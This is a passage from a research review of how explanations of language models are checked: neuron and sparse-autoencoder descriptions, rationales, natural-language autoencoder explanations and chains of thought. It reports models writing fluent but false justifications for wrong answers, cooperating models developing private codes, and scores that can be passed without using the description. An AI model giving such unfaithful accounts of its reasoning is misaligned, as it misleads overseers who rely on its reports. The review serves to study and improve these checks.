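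Broad descriptions remain a problem. Using 100 random silent texts instead of five raises the chance that "2001" occurs in at least one of them from 0.5 to only 9.5 per cent. If it does occur, the description would usually cause one mistake in 200 answers, lowering accuracy from 100 to 99.5 per cent. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random texts can't show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a certain context, because the word will rarely occur in them.

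Researchers can look for harder examples instead. EleutherAI had a model write ten texts to fit each description, and for a significant fraction of descriptions the texts did not activate the feature. The model that wrote the texts may have caused some of these failures. The method can also miss descriptions that are too narrow. A model given the description "'stop' after 'don't'" will never write "won't stop", so the test cannot show whether the feature fires on that phrase too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses both random texts on which the feature is silent and silent texts on which a similar feature fires, and it uses different models to write and test each description.

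A low score does not always mean the description is at fault. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps researchers find the cause by comparing descriptions from three models on three scores. The description may omit a pattern in the wording or context, or the feature may fire on such a mixture of texts that no short description would be accurate. The same description can also get very different scores. In one case from Paulo and colleagues, "verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because it was right about which words activated the feature but too vague about the sentences in which they did so.

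### High scores without reading the description

A model might also pass these tests without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored in the public database Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Most activating texts were 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation in the middle. A rule that ignored the description and the words, and answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked, was right 97.9 per cent of the time, compared with 83.8 per cent for the language models that had done the scoring.

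The database does not record which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks in the silent texts were in random places instead, the rule would be right 88 per cent of the time. A rule that only counts the marks was right 96.9 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's original data contain a similar clue, because the five excerpts with the strongest activations come first. Predicting activity throughout those five and none elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, whereas GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. GPT-4 could not have used this clue because it never received the order of the excerpts. A score of this size is therefore possible without any description, but this does not show that the scoring models relied on such clues. On the few fuzzing items where the position of the mark suggested the wrong answer, the models rarely chose that answer.

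Chen addresses this by cutting texts at random places and repeating the test with another feature's description. On these texts, the predictions of a commercial model called Jev had an average correlation of 0.331 with actual activity when it was given the right description, and 0.013 when it was given a wrong one. For an open model with eight billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore help predict activity. But this comparison can't separate the true parts of a description from the false ones, since even the description "the years 2000 and 2001" would do much better than a description of some other feature.

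### Scores that depend on the sample

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked whether a feature gets the same score when researchers repeat the process with an equally reasonable set-up. They changed the random sample of activating texts, the source of the texts, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of each description. They then calculated the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means that the features keep their relative scores, and the researchers regard anything below 0.5 as poor. The table shows the results for Pythia-160M, the smaller of their two models.

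| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Source of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Using a new random sample almost completely changed how the features ranked by simulation score. The ten highest-scoring features on one sample were about as likely to be in the top ten on another as features picked at random. Score differences between sources of text are harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently in computer code than in encyclopaedia articles. However, the scores also differed between two collections of general web text.

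Average scores were more stable, so they may still be useful for comparing large groups of features, although differences between types of SAE were small compared with the effects of the set-up. However, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that the features that contribute most to activations are systematically harder to interpret than the rest. An ordinary average can also hide this difference because it gives those features no extra weight.

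The study by van der Ben and colleagues tests whether scores are reliable, not whether descriptions are true. A perfectly repeatable score could still miss the error in "the years 2000 and 2001". But a score that changes with the sample is weak evidence about any single description, which is what someone has to rely on to learn what one feature does.

### From when a neuron fires to what it does

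A description can be right about when a neuron fires but give readers the wrong idea of what the model uses it for, because they tend to take a label such as "years" to mean that the model uses the neuron to handle years. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The model might use it to prepare to write a capital letter or to count sentences, and the description "full stops" would get the same score in both cases.

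Huang and colleagues tested this by swapping activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, replacing its activation with the value it has when the model reads "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The team ran such tests for six concepts, including numbers, places and verbs, which together cover 27 per cent of GPT-4's descriptions.

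The researchers found no single neuron that could change the answer, so they tested groups. Groups chosen by GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as random groups of the same size, though neurons for numbers did somewhat better than random ones. Single neurons may have too little influence to pass such a test, whatever their descriptions, but that does not explain the result for groups, because neurons they chose by measuring activity directly on the relevant words had much larger effects.

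Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. They scored such descriptions by how much easier they are to guess from the model's writing when researchers strengthen the feature. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this score, so a poor description of a feature's inputs does not mean that the feature has no clear function.

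Two studies of random networks show that a high score is weak evidence about function. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of their features scored about as well as those for trained models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models but fixed parts of the SAEs at random values. These SAEs had an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. A feature of a random network can still respond consistently to a particular word, because the word is in the input. A description that names the word would be true of the feature's activity, even though the network has learned nothing about the word.

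## Rationales that reveal the answer without being accurate

A good rationale should let a reader predict a model's answer, just as a good neuron description lets a reader predict when the neuron will fire. But a rationale can pass this test even if its words mean nothing to a person, or if it justifies the answer fluently but misstates the input.

### When two models share a code

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built rationales from words copied from the input. One model, the *selector*, picks a few words from a text, and another, the *predictor*, predicts a rating from those words alone. They trained both models on beer reviews whose writers had also rated the beer's appearance, smell and palate in stars. If a review gives five stars for appearance, the selector should pick a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

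Nobody tells the selector which words to pick. Both models learn by minimising the same cost:

cost = (squared error of the rating predicted from the kept words) + λ<sub>1</sub> × (number of kept words) + λ<sub>2</sub> × (number of switches between kept and dropped words)

The error term rewards sufficiency, and the other two terms favour short rationales made up of phrases. The method did well on the beer reviews. For appearance, the selector kept 14 per cent of the words, and 96 per cent of these came from sentences people had labelled as being about appearance.

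The training objective does not depend on whether the kept words mean the same to the predictor as to a person. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes how a selector that can predict the label itself could keep the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor then only has to detect which end of the review the word came from. The one-word rationale always leads to the right label, even if the word is "the". This is a private code, like the swapped names that an NLA could learn.

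To look for such codes, Yu and colleagues trained the earlier method to sort short comments on a beer's appearance into positive and negative, with a tight limit on how much text it could select. It tended to select colour words. It kept only "dark-brown/black color" from a comment that praised a beer's "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Yu and colleagues suspect that the pair used some colours as a signal for "positive" and others for "negative". Accuracy on new comments was 76.4 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for a model with the full text, which fits a code that worked mainly on the training data. But colour is also part of how a beer looks, so the evidence for a code is only suggestive.

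Their remedy is a third model that tries to predict the label from the words the selector dropped. If the selector uses a code, the real clues stay behind and the third model does well. The selector therefore pays an extra penalty:

penalty = max(0, error from the kept words − error from the dropped words + *h*)

The penalty disappears only when the dropped words are less informative than the kept ones by at least the margin *h*. The penalty made the most difference for a selector that predicts the label first and then picks words to match, since such a selector can easily learn a code. When this selector was trained without the third model, accuracy on the short comments was 87.0 per cent using the words it kept and 85.8 per cent using the words it dropped. With the third model, the figures were 85.3 and 73.6 per cent. On longer reviews, the share of kept words that matched human annotations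 rose from 68 to 86 per cent.

Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the dropped words still contained many clues. Some comments probably have more clues than the length limit allows the selector to keep. The penalty also doesn't prevent coded words, because a selector that keeps all the real clues and has room for one more word can add a coded one without increasing the penalty.

### What readers infer from selected words

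When a rationale consists only of copied words, any false claims come from readers' interpretations. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) list what people may reasonably conclude from highlighted words: that the words support the decision, that they are enough to reach it, that the model chose them before deciding, or that they include everything that informed the decision. Training a selector and a predictor together does not guarantee that any of these conclusions is true.

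In one of their invented examples, a reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it treats this one as negative. It has also learned to imitate human rationales, and people avoid giving reasons like that, so it passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor. A reader concludes that the model gave too much weight to a mild complaint, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the label. The highlight is faithful in the narrow sense that the predictor received nothing else, but it omits the cause of the decision.

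Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether real selections could carry hidden signals by training a classifier on the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. When the method of Lei and colleagues selected the words, the classifier predicted the model's decision 69 per cent of the time on film reviews, where guessing gives 50 per cent, and 41 per cent of the time on news articles, where guessing gives 25 per cent. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove that the model's predictor uses the positions. The positions could also be related to the decision for an innocent reason, for instance if people tend to put praise and criticism in different parts of a review.

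Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the predictor first decides from the full text and the selector then has to find words from which the same predictor reaches the same decision. The selector can no longer determine the decision, and readers can take the words as evidence for it, though not as a complete account. But this check only tests whether the words are sufficient for the decision, and many selections may pass it. They therefore add that the words should explain why the model chose one answer rather than a particular alternative.

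### Simulatability and label leakage

Written rationales can also be false in the ordinary sense. Researchers often judge them by *simulatability*, which is how well a person or another model can predict the original model's answer from the input and the rationale.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, point out that a reader can predict the answer without learning anything useful from the rationale. The answer may be obvious from the input, or the rationale may give it away, which they call *label leakage*. They treat a rationale as leaking if the reader can predict the answer from it without the input. By this measure, about 85 per cent of human rationales leak on a set of commonsense questions, and about 97 per cent leak in natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open.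 Leakage is therefore normal, and the aim is to control for it rather than forbid it.

For each example, let *a* be 1 if the reader predicts the model's answer correctly from the input and the rationale, and 0 otherwise. Let *b* be the same for the input alone. The leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is:

LAS<sub>1</sub> = average of (*a* − *b*) over the rationales that leak

LAS<sub>0</sub> = average of (*a* − *b*) over the rationales that do not leak

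LAS = (LAS<sub>0</sub> + LAS<sub>1</sub>) / 2

Suppose that eight of ten rationales leak the answer and raise the number of correct predictions in their group from five to eight, while the other two make no difference. The overall improvement is 3/10, or 0.30. LAS averages the improvements in the two groups with equal weight, so it is (0 + 3/8) / 2, or about 0.19.

Adjusting for leakage can change how a system is rated. In one inference experiment, the reader predicted the model's answers 93.7 per cent of the time with the rationales, but LAS was −15.8 percentage points because the rationales that did not leak the answer tended to mislead the reader. Human rationales had an LAS of 4.3 points on the same task.

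However, LAS never compares the rationale with the input. Here is an invented example:

- Premise: "A woman with a suitcase is waiting at a bus stop."
- Hypothesis: "The woman is going on holiday."
- Model's answer: the premise leaves this open.
- Rationale: "A man with a briefcase may be going to work rather than on holiday."

The premise mentions neither a man nor a briefcase, but "may be" and "rather than" still reveal the answer to someone who has only the rationale. If the suitcase would have led the reader to guess "entails" from the premise and hypothesis alone, this example gets the maximum score of 1. An accurate rationale, such as "A woman with a suitcase may be travelling for work", would get the same score.

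Human approval is not a reliable way to evaluate rationales. Hase and colleagues had crowd workers rate rationales on a five-point scale and found that the strongest predictor of a high rating was whether the rationale leaked the answer. The ratings did not correlate well with leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS).

### Checking GPT-3's explanations against the text

In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) separately scored whether an explanation is *consistent*, meaning that it entails the model's answer, and whether it is *factual*, meaning that the text supports it. One of their tests has 250 artificial puzzles, each with eight short sentences about who does what to whom and who has which job. The explanations follow a fixed pattern, so a program can check them.

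In one puzzle, Amy is an engineer, Kevin is a pilot, Sarah answers Amy and Eric answers Kevin. When asked who answers a pilot, the model said Sarah, explaining that Amy is a pilot and Sarah answers Amy. The explanation fits the model's answer, but Amy is not a pilot and the right answer is Eric.

The table shows the results as percentages for GPT-3 and two of its successors. The models wrote the explanation either before or after the answer.

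| Model | Order | Right answers | Factual explanations | Consistent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Explanation first | 46.8 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| GPT-3 | Answer first | 52.4 | 52.4 | 83.2 |
| InstructGPT | Explanation first | 58.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 |
| InstructGPT | Answer first | 54.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | Explanation first | 86.0 | 91.6 | 85.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | Answer first | 81.6 | 83.2 | 96.4 |

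In all three models, explanations written after the answer were more consistent with it but less often factual. This makes sense because a model that has already given a wrong answer can justify it only by misstating the text or arguing badly, and these models usually misstated the text.

The published percentages also show that a false explanation was a good warning of a wrong answer. When InstructGPT answered before explaining, it gave false explanations for 17 of the 137 puzzles it got right and 104 of the 113 it got wrong. Ye and Durrett used this to reject any answer whose explanation was false and move on to the model's next candidate, which raised accuracy by 22 points to 74.8 per cent.

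Explanations for the puzzles are unusually easy to check, but for questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the researchers had to judge InstructGPT's explanations by hand. They found 80 per cent factual when the explanation came before the answer and 69 per cent when it came after.

### What STaR's filter lets through

If false rationales usually accompany wrong answers, discarding wrong answers should remove most false rationales. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) bases a training method on this assumption. A model writes a rationale and an answer for each question in a large set. The method keeps every rationale that ends in the right answer, trains the original model on those, and repeats with the improved model.

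When the model gets a question wrong, it receives the right answer as a hint and writes a rationale for it. The training data then include this rationale without the hint. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the method brought a model with six billion parameters to 72.5 per cent accuracy, about the same as a model 30 times larger trained to answer directly.

The filter removes fewer bad rationales when bad reasoning can easily reach the right answer. It works well for addition problems, because a wrong intermediate step almost always leads to a wrong sum. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess passes one time in five. If half of all rationales are bad and lead to a random choice, while the good ones always lead to the right answer, then one in six of the rationales that the filter keeps is bad. For yes-or-no questions, the share is one in three. With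 the hint, even a bad rationale will usually end in the right answer, so the filter removes almost nothing.

Zelikman and colleagues publish some of the bad rationales that passed. Asked where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run home, the model made the true but irrelevant statement that squirrels are not small dogs, and concluded that the answer was a tree. Another question was where Billy might have been while waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport but then answered "train station", the answer in the data set. This happened in experiments where the model kept seeing hints during training, and it had apparently learned to copy the hinted answer regardless of the rationale.

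Training still seems to have improved the rationales on average. For questions the model answered correctly both before and after training, crowd workers were 30 per cent more likely to rank the later rationale higher. Given what Hase and colleagues found about ratings, this is modest evidence of better reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues describe filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem for tasks where guessing often succeeds.

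### Whether the gap has narrowed

Those models are now far behind the best ones, and recent studies report much more accurate rationales, at least when the facts are well established or supplied to the model. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of editing medical knowledge in language models, another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored the generated rationales between 4.91 and 5.0 out of 5 for accuracy, and three people checked a subset. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) gave a model a verified fact about a product's sustainability to use in a recommendation. GPT-5.2 judged that 99.2 per cent of the explanations stated the fact correctly and that none contradicted it.

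Tools also reduce errors. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) examined individual errors in models' medical calculations. Letting the model run code cut arithmetic errors by roughly 83 per cent, and giving it the right formula reduced formula errors.

The remaining errors are harder to spot than an engineer being called a pilot. In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025), clinicians rated models' justifications of medical answers and identified the most incorrect claim in each one that didn't get full marks. The study reports frequent errors about cause and effect between diseases and exposures. Models tended to overstate an association or claim a cause without enough evidence. A rationale with one such claim among ten sound ones could still get a high overall score.

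The gap has therefore narrowed for simple facts that a model can look up or copy, but not closed. None of these studies repeats Ye and Durrett's test on a current model, so they do not show how much the gap has narrowed. The closest modern counterpart is *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence* (2026), which studies models compressed by quantization, or storing their weights less precisely. It measures whether a judge can recover the answer to a medical exam question from the rationale, and separately counts unsupported claims. The judge also sees the question and the options, so it is told not to use outside medical knowledge. As the title indicates, a compressed model can keep its accuracy while its explanations lose evidence.

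More accurate facts do not make a rationale faithful either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

### How readers respond

Readers often cannot tell good rationales from bad ones. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Kabir and colleagues in which models' answers to programming questions often contained incorrect information, but users sometimes preferred them because they were well written.

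Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affect trust when readers cannot check the answer. They recruited people who had finished high school, in five groups of 25, and showed each person eight very hard maths, physics and chemistry problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether an answer was right.

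| What readers saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

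The table only partly supports Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Both led people to accept more right answers, but traces didn't change how often people accepted wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by four points, which could easily be chance with about 100 judgements in each group. A safer conclusion is that these explanations did little to help people catch wrong answers.

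The study also varied whether the answer was right, not whether each statement was true. Because arguments for right answers can also contain false claims, the results do not isolate the effect of false claims.

People were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. In 83 per cent of cases, they said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the traces. But R1 had written the traces before answering, while a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments afterwards.

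Readers accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. One of the arguments is always for a false conclusion, so this format probably contains more faulty claims than an argument for the right answer alone. The format may help because readers have to compare the arguments instead of going along with one.

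## What happens when single claims are deleted or changed

A score for a whole explanation does not show which claims the score depends on. To find out, researchers change one claim, keep the rest of the text and measure how much worse the receiver does. They have run this edit test on NLA explanations, where the receiver is the reconstructor, and on chains of thought, where the receiver is the model that then writes the answer.

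### How the edit test works

Let *r*(*z*) be the receiver's score on the explanation *z*, and let *z*′ be the same explanation after someone deletes or replaces the claim *c*. Then:

dependence on *c* = *r*(*z*) − *r*(*z*′)

Replacing a claim usually does more damage than deleting it. In the earlier example of Mike, Anna and their pets, deleting a true name raises the loss from 0 to 0.586, while replacing it with the false one raises it to 2. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports the same pattern in real explanations of activations from the open model Gemma 3 12B, where replacing a paragraph with one from a random explanation consistently did more harm than removing it.

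Researchers have to check separately whether the claim is true, and combining the two checks gives four cases:

| | The receiver relies on the claim | The receiver ignores the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "The pet is a dog", when it is | A correct remark that does not affect the reconstruction |
| **False** | "Labrador" for a dog of another breed, or "Anna" as a code for Mike | "The passage comes from a Norwegian newspaper" |

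If the receiver relied on all the true claims and none of the false ones, an auditor could detect false claims by checking which claims the receiver didn't rely on. Every claim in the top right or bottom left of the table makes this check less reliable.

### Deleting true and false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations by their Opus 4.6 NLA. On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text increased the error more than deleting unrelated ones, as one would expect if some false claims stand in for something true. Both differences were noisy in individual explanations, and the researchers concluded that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

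Truth may not be the only reason for the difference between true and false claims. Claims about themes are true more often than claims about details, and they may also affect the reconstruction more. Comparing true and false claims of the same kind and length would separate the effect of truth from the effect of the kind of claim.

The same team also rewrote explanations to make them coherent, partly by removing contradictory claims, and the FVE fell substantially. Contradictory claims can't all be true. If an explanation gives three different real names for one person, for example, at least two are false. The drop therefore suggests that some false claims were helping the reconstructor, although the rewriting may also have removed true information.

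### Flipping 1,517 specific claims

Dingeto ran a larger test on the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model picked out the specific claims that stood out in explanations of web text. For each claim, it then wrote a version of the explanation that changed only that claim. The score was the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the activation, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original explanations averaged 0.84. The table shows how many of the 1,517 claims the reconstruction depended on, under three definitions of dependence.

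| Drop in score that counts as dependence | Share of claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| More than 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| More than 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

The results depend heavily on the quality of the edits. One model that Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68.4 per cent of the time. Most of its invalid edits also rewrote the surrounding text, which made dependence look about seven times as common. The figures in the table come from another model, whose edits were valid 99.3 per cent of the time.

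Dingeto calls the figure of about 2 per cent a lower bound because the method is not very sensitive. In a control test, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5 per cent, still a small minority.

The share may be low partly because the activation does not contain the details. Dingeto trained linear probes to read facts directly from activations. After correction for chance, the probes recovered specific facts about 6 per cent of the time and the general topic about 18 per cent.

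Dingeto concludes that an explanation's score depends on its general meaning. Paraphrasing reduced the score only from 0.84 to 0.75, while masking all the content words reduced it to 0.04. These results rule out a code that depends on exact wording, but they don't show whether the score depends on the explanation's topics or its details, because masking removes both.

### Choosing between accounts that differ in one claim

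Denamganaï compared each original explanation with a copy in which one claim had been changed. The test used a released NLA for the same target model and 40 real chat conversations. A language model that had not trained with the NLA made the changes. In one case, it replaced "trademark" with "copyright", which misstated the area of law the user was asking about, and kept the other eight claims. The reconstructor then turned both versions into vectors, and the test favored the original if its vector was closer to the activation.

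| What the original competed against | Comparisons the original won |
|---|---|
| Explanations of other activations | 100% (320 of 320) |
| The same explanation with one claim falsified | 60.2% |
| The same explanation with one word replaced mechanically | 48.0–50.9%, depending on the method |

The result for falsified claims comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it could be due to chance. Falsifying two or four claims did not clearly make the choice easier. The altered explanations were still matched to the correct activation out of 40 candidates 94.9 per cent of the time, compared with 95.0 per cent for the originals.

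There may be a weak preference for the original claims. In a paired comparison, originals did 14.5 points better against versions with one falsified claim than against versions with a mechanical word swap (*p* = 0.048). Denamganaï had instead expected fluent false versions to be harder to reject.

The angles between the vectors explain why the choice is so hard. Changing one token turned the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees on average, but the original reconstruction already missed the activation by about 22 degrees. The turn was also almost at right angles to the existing error. For an exact right angle:

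cos(new error) = cos(22°) × cos(1.6°)

The reconstructor's new error is therefore about 22.06 degrees. Denamganaï measured the same increase of 0.06 degrees for falsified claims, which were worded almost the same as the originals. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much.

The figure of 60.2 per cent has a further weakness, because Denamganaï assumes that the original explanation is true. If an original claim was already false, altering it only replaces one false claim with another. Suppose that a share *s* of the original claims were true, and that a perfect judge always chose a true claim over a false one and guessed between two false ones. The original would then win this share of comparisons:

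*s* + (1 − *s*)/2

With *s* at 20 per cent, a perfect judge would favour the original only 60 per cent of the time. Lek and colleagues found support for just 7.4 per cent of the claims in a released NLA for this target model, though they used different texts. The win rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the reconstructor detects truth. The angles are better evidence, because they show that the reconstructor barely responds to a change in one claim, whichever version is true.

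### Why specific details can still matter together

An experiment posted on the forum LessWrong seems to contradict these results. *Anthropic's NLA (Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* examines the Qwen 3.6-27B NLA. About 90 per cent of the names, numbers and quotations in this NLA's explanations had no support in the text. The author rewrote 400 explanations in two ways. One version replaced all the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind, while the other kept them and changed the topics and descriptions of style. The author then repeated the test on NLAs released by Anthropic.

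| NLA | FVE of the originals | Loss from replacing specifics | Loss from rewriting topics and style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.413 | 0.219 | 0.072 |
| Released by Anthropic | 0.712 | 0.394 | 0.103 |

In both cases, replacing the specifics removed a little over half of the FVE, while rewriting the topics removed about a sixth or a seventh. The post concludes that the reconstructor relies mainly on the named details, even though most of them are false. Dingeto, by contrast, found that the reconstructor depends on very few of them.

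The two findings can both be right. No experiment has compared the two methods on the same explanations, so the following reasons are inferences from the separate results.

Dingeto changed one claim at a time and counted only those whose effect passed a threshold, so twenty claims could each fall short of it and still matter a great deal together. Denamganaï estimated that changing about 62 tokens would turn the reconstruction by 22 degrees, compared with 1.6 degrees for one token. If the turn grows smoothly between these points and stays at right angles to the existing error, changing 20 tokens adds roughly 40 times as much error as changing one.

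Explanations repeat information. Suppose the verbalizer writes "Mike has a dog. Mike walks it every day." Deleting either "Mike" may make no difference, because the receiver can still get the name from the other sentence. Deleting both raises the loss to 0.586. In that case, deleting one mention at a time would miss the receiver's dependence on the name.

Some quotations matter more than others. In the earlier deletion tests, the last paragraph, which quotes the final token, mattered far more than the other two. *Some observations about NLA explanations* also found that activations at whole words were easier to reconstruct than those at spaces or punctuation, probably because a word reveals more about what the model is processing.

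Replacing every quotation probably replaces the quoted final token too. This weakens the conclusion that the reconstruction depends mostly on false details. Even if 90 per cent of the specifics are false, the other 10 per cent may include a correct quotation of the final token, and replacing it may account for much of the loss. Denamganaï's method could not have had this effect because it protected quotations from editing.

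The last paragraph may not always be the most important. *NLA thought anchors*, a post about explanations of a model's work on school maths problems, found that the first sentence mattered most for reconstruction. It used a different method, in which the verbalizer wrote 40 alternatives for each sentence. If the verbalizer also rewrote everything after that sentence, the first sentence's measured importance would include its influence on the rest of the explanation. The posts also examined different target models and kinds of token.

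That experiment also shows that a single detail can matter when the activation represents it. Deleting every mention of the model's final answer from an explanation made the reconstruction worse. At the marker just before the answer, the effect was larger when the model went on to answer correctly, but at the answer itself, it was about the same for right and wrong answers.

Changing a name can also change an explanation's topic. In one LessWrong example, an edit replaced "Bing Maps" with "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond, WA" with "Austin". The FVE fell by 0.89, enough to make the reconstruction worse than guessing the average activation. But replacing "Bing Maps" also turned an explanation about maps into one about payments. Another edit changed "technical geospatial context" to "financial accounting scenario" but kept "Bing Maps", so the explanation still mentioned maps, and the FVE fell by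 only 0.003. Changing "Bing Maps" to "Google Maps" would better test the effect of the name itself.

**Edited text can be unusual.** The reconstructor was trained on the verbalizer's own explanations, which seldom combine a payment company with geography, so it may handle such a mixture badly for reasons unrelated to any particular claim. Dingeto's finding about oversized edits shows how large such side effects can be.

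On this reading, the reconstructor depends heavily on the specific details as a group, but usually not on any single one. It is unknown how much of that dependence is on false details. A researcher could measure this by replacing one, two, four and eight details in the same explanations, separately for true and false details, while keeping the topic and the final token fixed.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

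An edit can also test whether an explanation identifies something the target model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". They ran the NLA at the line break, before the model had written the second line. The explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned the rhyme. It also misquoted the poem, for example by including a line about eating the carrot quickly.

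The team then changed the explanation throughout, from "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". As in their experiment with odd and even numbers, they pushed the model's activation *h* in the direction of Δ, the difference between the reconstructions of the two versions:

new *h* = *h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The team applied the push only at the line break, and α sets its strength. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The method worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended with a comment about its own humour.

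The successful edit is causal evidence that the explanation captured something that affects the model's next line. If the explanation had no connection to the model's plans, editing it would be unlikely to produce a direction that replaces the rabbit with a mouse so specifically. The edit also shows that an explanation's theme can be useful even when its quotations are invented.

The evidence for a plan is weaker. "Mouse" does not rhyme with "grab it", so the push changed the last word but did not produce another rhyming couplet. The researchers acknowledge that it may just have made words like "mouse" more likely. The experiment with odd and even numbers avoids this problem, because the edit changed only the wording about rewards. Pushing the activation in a random direction had less effect. However, the model's original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt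 and apparently did not occur on Anthropic's public service.

Replacing the activation entirely is a stricter test because the model then has only the reconstruction at that point. When the team replaced it with a reconstruction from the edited explanation, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. Claude Haiku 3.5 consistently switched to "mouse", but for that model the team used an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The choice of layer may therefore explain some of the failures with Opus.

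None of these tests can show that a particular sentence is true. The team changed every mention of the rabbit at once, including those inside false quotations, so the result is evidence for the shared theme but not for the accuracy of each statement.

### Inserting mistakes into a chain of thought

The equivalent test for a chain of thought is to insert a mistake and see whether the final answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this with an early Anthropic model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a model add a mistake to one step, discarded the later steps, and let the original model continue from there. The answer often changed on some tasks but mostly stayed the same on others. In the study's other tests, larger models tended to depend less on their written reasoning.

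In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on competition maths, using the open model Qwen3-4B. For each of 100 problems, another model wrote a first step with exactly one subtle error. Qwen3-4B had to continue from there, with instructions to correct any errors it noticed.

In one problem, a square and a regular heptagon share a side, and the task is to find the angle between two of their other sides. The inserted step gives the interior angle of a regular polygon with *n* sides as 180*n*/(*n* − 2) degrees, with the fraction inverted. The correct formula, 180(*n* − 2)/*n*, gives about 128.6 degrees for a heptagon, so the answer is 360 − 90 − 128.6, or about 141.4 degrees. The inserted formula gives 252 degrees for the heptagon and an answer of 18 degrees. A model could notice the mistake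 because no interior angle of a regular polygon exceeds 180 degrees.

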